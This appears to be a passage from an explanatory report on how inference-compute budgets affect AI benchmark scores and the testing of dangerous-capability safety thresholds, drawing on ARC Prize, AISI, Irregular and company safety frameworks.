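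With reasoning effort set to none, Astra did better on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. A chart of the Standard scores against cost would also slope mostly downwards. This is probably because a model that thinks harder works out the game sooner and finishes in fewer moves, so the run costs less, rather than because spending more makes Astra worse. An effort setting is therefore a poor substitute for a budget, and a chart should state whether its axis shows the compute a model was allowed or the compute it used.

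OpenAI had complained two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was defending its own model and recommending its own programming interface, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

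ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, because the Standard one treats every company's models alike and the Provider Adapter is closer to how a company intends its model to work. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from the Provider Adapter, in the opening text of its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

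### Turning a curve into one number

People who buy models often need a ranking, but curves that cross don't give one. Ranking the models requires a rule for reducing each curve to a number, and different rules favour different models. METR lists the main options but doesn't recommend one for every purpose.

The invented models A and B from the earlier comparison show how the options differ. At x million tokens, A scores 40 + 10 · log₁₀ x percent and B scores 30 + 20 · log₁₀ x percent. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million and a human expert paid x dollars scores 10 + 30 · log₁₀ x percent.

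| Metric | Model A | Model B | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure ($10) | 50% | 50% | Gains at larger budgets |
| Score at the plateau | None in this range | None in this range | The cost of getting there; no value if the curve keeps rising |
| Expenditure at fixed score (60%) | $100 | $32 | Ability above the target; no value for a model that never reaches it |
| Returns to expenditure | 10 points per tenfold increase | 20 points per tenfold increase | The starting level; needs a regular curve |
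| Score net of cost ($1 per point) | 42.0 | 40.1 | Neutrality, since someone must price a point |
| Expenditure horizon | $32 | $100 | A finite value when agents beat humans at every budget |

The score net of cost is the largest value of s(x) − x/v, where s(x) is the score at a cost of x dollars and v is the dollar value of one percentage point. Model A has the higher net score when a point is worth $1. At $5 a point, Model B leads by 54.1 to 49.0 because the extra tokens are worth buying. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent matches or beats a human with the same budget. It uses the whole curve, but it also requires a human curve, and METR warns that it becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes.

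A score at a stated compute budget is good enough for most readers, and METR agrees that a raw score is fine when the curve flattens early. A low fixed budget can also distinguish models that would all score near 100 percent with a larger one. This advantage fades as models improve. AISI found that the newest models came close to solving all its longest cyber tasks even under the 2.5-million-token cap. Publishing the curve alongside the ranking lets readers with a different budget rank the models by a different rule.

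### Testing up to the plateau

Some evaluators prefer to raise the budget until the score stops improving and report that score. METR's original study of time horizons did this, and Verma recommends it because a score below the plateau partly reflects the cut-off. The plateau was easy to reach in the GSM8K test, where going from 512 to 1,024 tokens added only 1.14 points.

Brown objects that on hard tasks the plateau may lie beyond any practical budget. The cyber results support him, since all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But ARC Prize writes in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that a model's scores typically level off as its thinking time increases.

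Deciding whether a curve has flattened is also harder than it sounds. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope at the cap from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The researchers treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase in inference compute as a plateau, so the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. A benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task has 500 runs for each model and feedback condition. One success during the last doubling adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a single run can change whether the curve counts as a plateau. FrontierMath has only 60 runs, so one such success adds 1.7 points. The researchers call the rule a descriptive convention, and it should be read only as one.

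A curve can also level off because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because its score is already close to the maximum. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it could do no better, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the maximum score.

Brown's argument is stronger for long cyber tasks, while Verma's rule works for short questions. AISI treats a score as a lower bound when the curve is still rising at the compute cap. Publishing the curve's slope at the cap alongside the score would show readers how much the test may have missed.

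Even well-funded tests have practical limits. ARC Prize's policy limits each evaluation run on its semi-private tasks to $10,000, yet each of Astra's twelve listed results cost more than $17,000. Either ARC Prize made an exception or the policy is out of date.

### What leaderboards and announcements show now

ARC Prize began requiring cost figures when it tested o3. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the reason as "variable inference budget". The ARC Prize leaderboard now plots score against cost per task and joins each model's results at different reasoning levels with a line. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which outsiders can check. Among prominent leaderboards, this one comes closest to Brown's proposal, although Astra's results show that lines through effort settings need careful reading.

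Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* compares price, speed and latency, and lists the same model separately at different effort levels. In July 2026, for example, it listed Claude Opus 5 at both "max" and "xhigh". News coverage still tends to focus on the top score. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, for instance, reported in November that Fable 5.2 led the index with 65.

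Company announcements have started to include costs. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, it claimed that the Astra version beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra ran at "xhigh" effort and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. TecAdmin lists the same prices for both models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so nearly all of the cost difference must come from the number of tokens used and the share that were cached. The claim compares only one effort setting for each model. Fable might have scored almost as well at a lower, much cheaper setting, which only a curve would show.

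TecAdmin reports Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 as single scores, such as 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. In an independent review, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe the model as "smart but expensive" and say that many tasks already can't justify its price. OpenAI has published at least one performance curve. METR notes that in May 2026 the company reported how a model's chance of solving the Erdős unit-distance problem, a question in geometry, varied with test-time compute.

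## At what compute budget should a safety threshold be tested?

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide how much protection each model needs. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which existing safeguards are no longer enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for each kind of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand what score on each would suggest a model has crossed a threshold.

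Let τ be the threshold score and s(x) the model's score at budget x. If an evaluator tests at budget x₀ and finds that s(x₀) is at least τ, the model has reached the threshold, and a larger budget won't change that. If s(x₀) is below τ, the evaluator has only a lower bound on the model's score at larger budgets. An attacker who uses a larger budget B gets s(B), which may well be above τ.

This is awkward because companies rely heavily on low scores. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, OpenAI explains that a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score doesn't prove that it has. The tests are easier than a real attack, so a model that fails them presumably can't carry one out. That reasoning only works if the model would still fail the tests with the attacker's compute budget.

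### The Deep Think dispute

In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer about hard problems. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports scores of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the new version the same day. The announcement includes no safety results, and critics could not find a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests.

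Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought it would be "nuts" to skip the card after such a large jump in capability. He also worried that disclosure becomes a disadvantage if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny and those that publish nothing do not. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Google corrected its first statement and then held that its safety framework did not require new tests for the upgrade. It said it had run some anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz considered both the delay and the claim that testing was optional unacceptable.

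Brown replied that the critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more inference compute could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. He said companies had written most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute made much difference. If companies measured each model at large budgets from the start, releasing Deep Think would probably change little for safety compared with Gemini 3 Pro, except that casual users would get a good scaffold.

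Brown compared the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, which was already public. But the new Deep Think ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google didn't release until shortly afterwards, so outsiders couldn't yet have built a scaffold around that model. Calvin was therefore right to ask for safety results in this case, even if Brown's general argument is sound.

Mowshowitz proposed a sensible rule while he still believed that only the scaffold had changed. If outsiders could already match Google's scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one at the original release. If they couldn't, the new scaffold needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 on inference well is a large part of the difficulty, so a company that sells the finished method gives malicious users something new.

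According to Mowshowitz, Google's later safety reports concluded that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once its higher cost was taken into account. That is reassuring only about people who can't afford the extra cost.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's case that the risks are acceptable. Google looks for such increases when it finishes a round of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. A mode that only gives an existing model more inference compute involves no new training, so it could go unchecked.

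### What larger budgets found

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published tests of roughly the kind Brown wanted. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the history of long runs, as AISI also did in its later study.

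The newer models gained more than the older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget.

An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 on the easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000 per model at AISI's average. That is little for a company launching a frontier model, so cost is a poor reason to stop a hacking test at 2 million tokens.

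AISI warns that its study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. AISI also mentions METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. GPT-5.5's system card reported this figure alongside Irregular's success rate. When the budget is very small, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, cost per success falls at first but eventually rises again, because the extra money goes to runs in which the model has made a fatal mistake or is working on something it can't solve.

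The five invented runs from the previous section show how this works. Four succeeded, after 0.4, 1.5, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth failed. If each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap, the figures are:

| Cap per attempt (tokens) | Successes | Total tokens used | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 4.4 million | 4.4 million |
| 2 million | 2 | 7.9 million | 4.0 million |
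| 3 million | 3 | 10.9 million | 3.6 million |
| 5 million | 3 | 14.9 million | 5.0 million |
| 8 million | 4 | 20.9 million | 5.2 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 22.9 million | 5.7 million |

The expected cost per success is lowest with a cap of 3 million tokens, which is useful for estimating what an attack would cost somebody who can keep retrying. AISI also suggests that evaluators can use the cheapest cap to estimate capability well without overspending, but this is less convincing for a safety threshold. The model succeeds 60 percent of the time at 3 million tokens and 80 percent of the time at 8 million. On a harder set of tasks, the cheapest cap could be too low for the model to solve the most dangerous task even once. An evaluator who wants to know whether an attack is possible at all has to test at higher caps.

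### Projecting beyond the largest test

AISI gives a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. Suppose that a company's threshold is 40 percent. The budget has grown 25-fold, so the slope of a straight line on a logarithmic axis is

(30 − 5) / log₁₀ 25 ≈ 17.9 points per tenfold increase

The model's score is 10 points below the threshold. Gaining those points takes about 3.6 times the budget (10^(10/17.9)), so the line crosses the threshold at around 180 million tokens.

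This estimate is fragile, partly because a straight line can't be right at every budget. It falls below zero at budgets under about 1 million tokens and passes 100 percent at about 410 billion. A logistic curve, which flattens out as it approaches 0 and 100 percent, fits the same two points and reaches 40 percent at about 99 million tokens. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but the gap is much larger for a threshold of 80 percent, where the straight line gives 31 billion tokens and the logistic curve 1.5 billion. Neither method allows for a plateau. If scores levelled off at 35 percent, for example, the model would never reach 40 percent.

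Small errors in the measured scores also change the budget at which the straight line reaches 40 percent. If the true success rates were 8 and 26 percent, the line would reach 40 percent at about 610 million tokens. If they were 3 and 35 percent, it would do so at about 83 million. Errors of that size would be unsurprising with 100 attempts at each budget.

The effect of repeated attempts looks easier to forecast. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens use the same total as one attempt of 50 million. If the model has a 5 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 72 percent of the tasks at least once. But if it always solves the same one task in 20 and fails the rest, it will still solve only 5 percent. The evaluator therefore needs a success rate for each task, and measuring very low rates takes many attempts.

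AISI says that evaluators may need ways to estimate long-run performance from shorter runs that use less compute, and Brown has said that there has been little research on this. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the number in October 2024.

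For moderate budgets, evaluators can run the longer test instead of projecting its result. If costs rise in proportion to the cap, a run capped at 180 million tokens would cost about $36 on average. Evaluators have to rely on projection only for budgets they can't afford, where it is least reliable.

### Whose budget counts?

Brown points out that a state could spend more than $10 million on a single task. At the token price of AISI's most expensive runs, that would buy roughly 8 trillion tokens, about 20 times the number at which the straight line passes 100 percent. No evaluator can usefully extrapolate that far from a test at 50 million tokens.

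Most people who might misuse a model have far less money, but they can still afford more compute than many tests allow. At AISI's average cost, 2 million tokens would come to about 40 cents, and $1,000 would pay for 100 attempts at the full 50 million. Ordinary use is a reasonable guide to accidents and everyday errors, but a test budget based on it would underestimate what almost anyone planning a serious attack could spend.

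The wording of a threshold often indicates which budget is relevant. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons concerns help for "novice" actors with basic technical training, so a test at $10 million would not be relevant. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, so testing it with a few dollars of compute per attempt would make little sense.

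Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a price. A model can cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If a day of a researcher's work costs $2,000, a test should allow up to $10,000 of compute for the same work. This is the clearest answer to the budget question in any of the companies' policies. Other thresholds could also include a price. A cyber threshold, for example, could specify the most an attacker would pay for a successful break-in.

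For the same kind of risk, Google notes that no other group is likely to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does. So it may use its own experience of speeding up research as evidence, alongside formal tests. The compute budget is then the amount Google's largest internal projects use.

Any fixed budget goes out of date as prices fall. At Cottier's rates of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, a capability that costs $10 million today would cost $1,000 in between 16 months and a little over four years. Those rates come from benchmarks, and attacks may not become cheaper as quickly, but a company should still test at a budget that covers what attackers will be able to afford by the time it withdraws the model. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them or add safeguards later.

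Time is a harder limit than money for some tests. Brown expects that agents may eventually keep making progress on a task for a year. Companies release models more often than that, so a complete test would finish after the model had been replaced. An attacker would face the same delay, though, and would probably switch to the newer model partway through. Very long single runs may therefore be less worrying than many simultaneous attempts on a large budget, which evaluators can test in days.

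If the curve is still rising at the largest budget an evaluator can afford, the developer can assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required this whenever the company could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Under this approach, some models will get restrictions they don't need, which can hinder legitimate work in security and biology.

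### What companies commit to

The companies' policies differ in how much they specify about elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) is the most specific about token budgets.

| Policy | Elicitation | Inference budget |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Highest-capability settings, best available scaffolds, a version of the model that rarely refuses | No figure; treats any one-time result as a lower bound |
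| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Allows for uncertainty from better scaffolds and elicitation | No figure; repeats the lower-bound principle |
| Google, April 2026 | Scaffolding and other aids suited to the threat | "Appropriate" inference compute, with no figure |
| Meta, April 2026 | A scaffold designed for the task; may include fine-tuning and removing refusals | A "generous token budget", up to the maximum context length or the plateau |
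| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific rule | No rule for tests |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, doesn't give the compute budget OpenAI uses for testing safety thresholds.

An evaluator who stops at the context length, the amount of text that a model can hold in memory at once, would follow Meta's rule but could still miss much of the curve. A model can now work far beyond that length. AISI's runs reached 50 million tokens because the software kept condensing their history.

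The token budget can decide the outcome of Meta's first cyber test. If a model solves fewer than 75 percent of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, in every category, Meta concludes that its risk is "moderate or lower". If it solves 75 percent or more in any category, Meta runs harder tests and won't deploy the model until they are finished. Suppose AISI's hypothetical model takes this test, all the challenges are equally difficult, and the attempts are independent. With 2 million tokens, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, so the model solves 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, of the challenges and is rated moderate or lower. With 50 million tokens, each attempt has a 30 percent chance, so the model solves 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, and Meta can't deploy it before the harder tests are finished.

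Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its first policy, in 2023, mentioned using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced this with a more general duty to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. The May 2025 version required Anthropic to show that researchers with enough resources to represent "realistic attackers" could not get dangerous results from the model. The July 2026 version has no equivalent requirement, though Anthropic still promises to publish its evaluations in regular risk reports.

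A flexible rule makes sense when methods change this fast, but outsiders need to know what the company did. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best), though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only a brief summary of its frontier safety tests, according to Mowshowitz. Meta promises that its safety reports will describe elicitation and the "time and resources spent". If every company did this and gave scores at two or three compute budgets, readers could judge for themselves how close a model was to a threshold.

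### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws apply to models based partly on how much compute was used to train them. OpenAI notes that its Frontier Governance Framework depends on these legal compute thresholds, whereas its Preparedness Framework doesn't. Meta uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to decide which models its own policy covers.

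A training-compute threshold doesn't count inference compute. Deep Think scored 7.5 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, but the threshold treats them as the same model. A developer could also train a model just below the threshold and make up some of the lost performance by using more compute at inference time.

Training compute remains a convenient first filter because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and regulators don't need to agree on a benchmark. Meta adds a second criterion that covers any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than its existing models or the most advanced ones, even if the model is below the compute limit. But Meta still has to choose an inference budget before it can tell how capable such a model is.
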